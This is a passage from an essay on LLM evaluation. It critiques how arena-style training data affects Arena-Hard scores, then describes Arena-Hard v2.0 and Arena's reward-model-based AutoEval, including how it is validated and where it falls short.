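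The first half of that conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. MMLU is a multiple-choice test, so it doesn't measure how well a model writes an explanation or a program. Arena conversations may have taught the model to do this better in general, but that improvement would not show up in its MMLU score. The lack of a gain on MMLU shows only that the extra arena data did not add academic knowledge.

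A fairer comparison would train one copy of the model on arena conversations and another on the same number of WildChat conversations, then test both on Arena-Hard and WildBench. If the arena-trained copy scored higher on Arena-Hard but lower on WildBench, its advantage would depend on the prompt distribution. If it scored higher on both, arena data would be better training material for both kinds of prompts.

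The experiment shows that a developer with plenty of arena data can raise a model's Arena-Hard score a great deal without making the model better at everything. A high score is therefore harder to interpret when nobody outside the company knows what the model was trained on. Singh and colleagues point out that developers can also use the prompts without training on them directly, either to decide how much of each kind of data to include or to generate similar examples.

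### Arena-Hard v2.0 and AutoEval

LMArena released Arena-Hard v2.0 in April 2025, with 500 new hard prompts and a separate set of 250 creative-writing prompts. The creative-writing set addresses one of the original filter's clearest omissions, since few creative requests could score 6 under its criteria. Both sets come from the arena, so requests missing from the arena's pool are also missing from v2.0.

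In November 2025, Arena added an Expert category, which it describes as covering expert-level problems from real work. A month later, it recommended the category for telling the best models apart, the same reason Li and colleagues gave for selecting hard prompts.

On July 30, 2026, Arena introduced AutoEval, its newest substitute for voters, which gives new models a provisional score until enough people have voted on them. For AutoEval, Arena trained a reward model on millions of its users' votes instead of asking a general language model to judge. A reward model gives an answer a single number, and this one is trained to give higher numbers to the answers that voters prefer.

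To score a new model, AutoEval takes a real prompt and its two answers from a recent battle and replaces one answer with the new model's. The reward model scores both answers, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference between the two scores into the new model's share of the vote. Arena then combines these partial votes with people's votes on other models and calculates the ranking as usual. The process takes less than an hour.

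Arena tested AutoEval by training its reward model on data through April 2026 and scoring models released later. The rank correlation between these scores and those from live votes was above 0.98. When two models were more than 10 points apart on Arena's scale, AutoEval picked the better one over 90% of the time. Arena also found that its text reward model predicted people's preferences 8–10% more accurately than leading LLM judges did.

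AutoEval samples its prompts from live battles, so it isn't skewed toward difficult technical problems as Arena-Hard is. Its prompts should match Arena's usual mix, including whatever share are tests. Its accuracy measures how well it predicts arena votes, so it is open to the same objection as Arena-Hard's agreement with Arena.

The reward model's input also doesn't include the visitor's purpose. If a tester and a pupil send the same question but want different answers, the model has to give each answer the same score for both of them. That score will lean towards the preferences of whichever group votes on such questions more often.

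AutoEval makes it much easier to test whether the ranking changes with the source of the prompts. Arena can choose which prompts the reward model votes on, and presents this as a way to evaluate particular subjects. It could also run the same models on prompts that visitors have marked as organic requests, or on a sample from an ordinary chatbot, and compare the rankings. The reward model might be less accurate on prompts unlike those it was trained on, so Arena would need some human votes to check it. For images, Arena reports strong results on a benchmark from outside its site, but it gives no such result for text.
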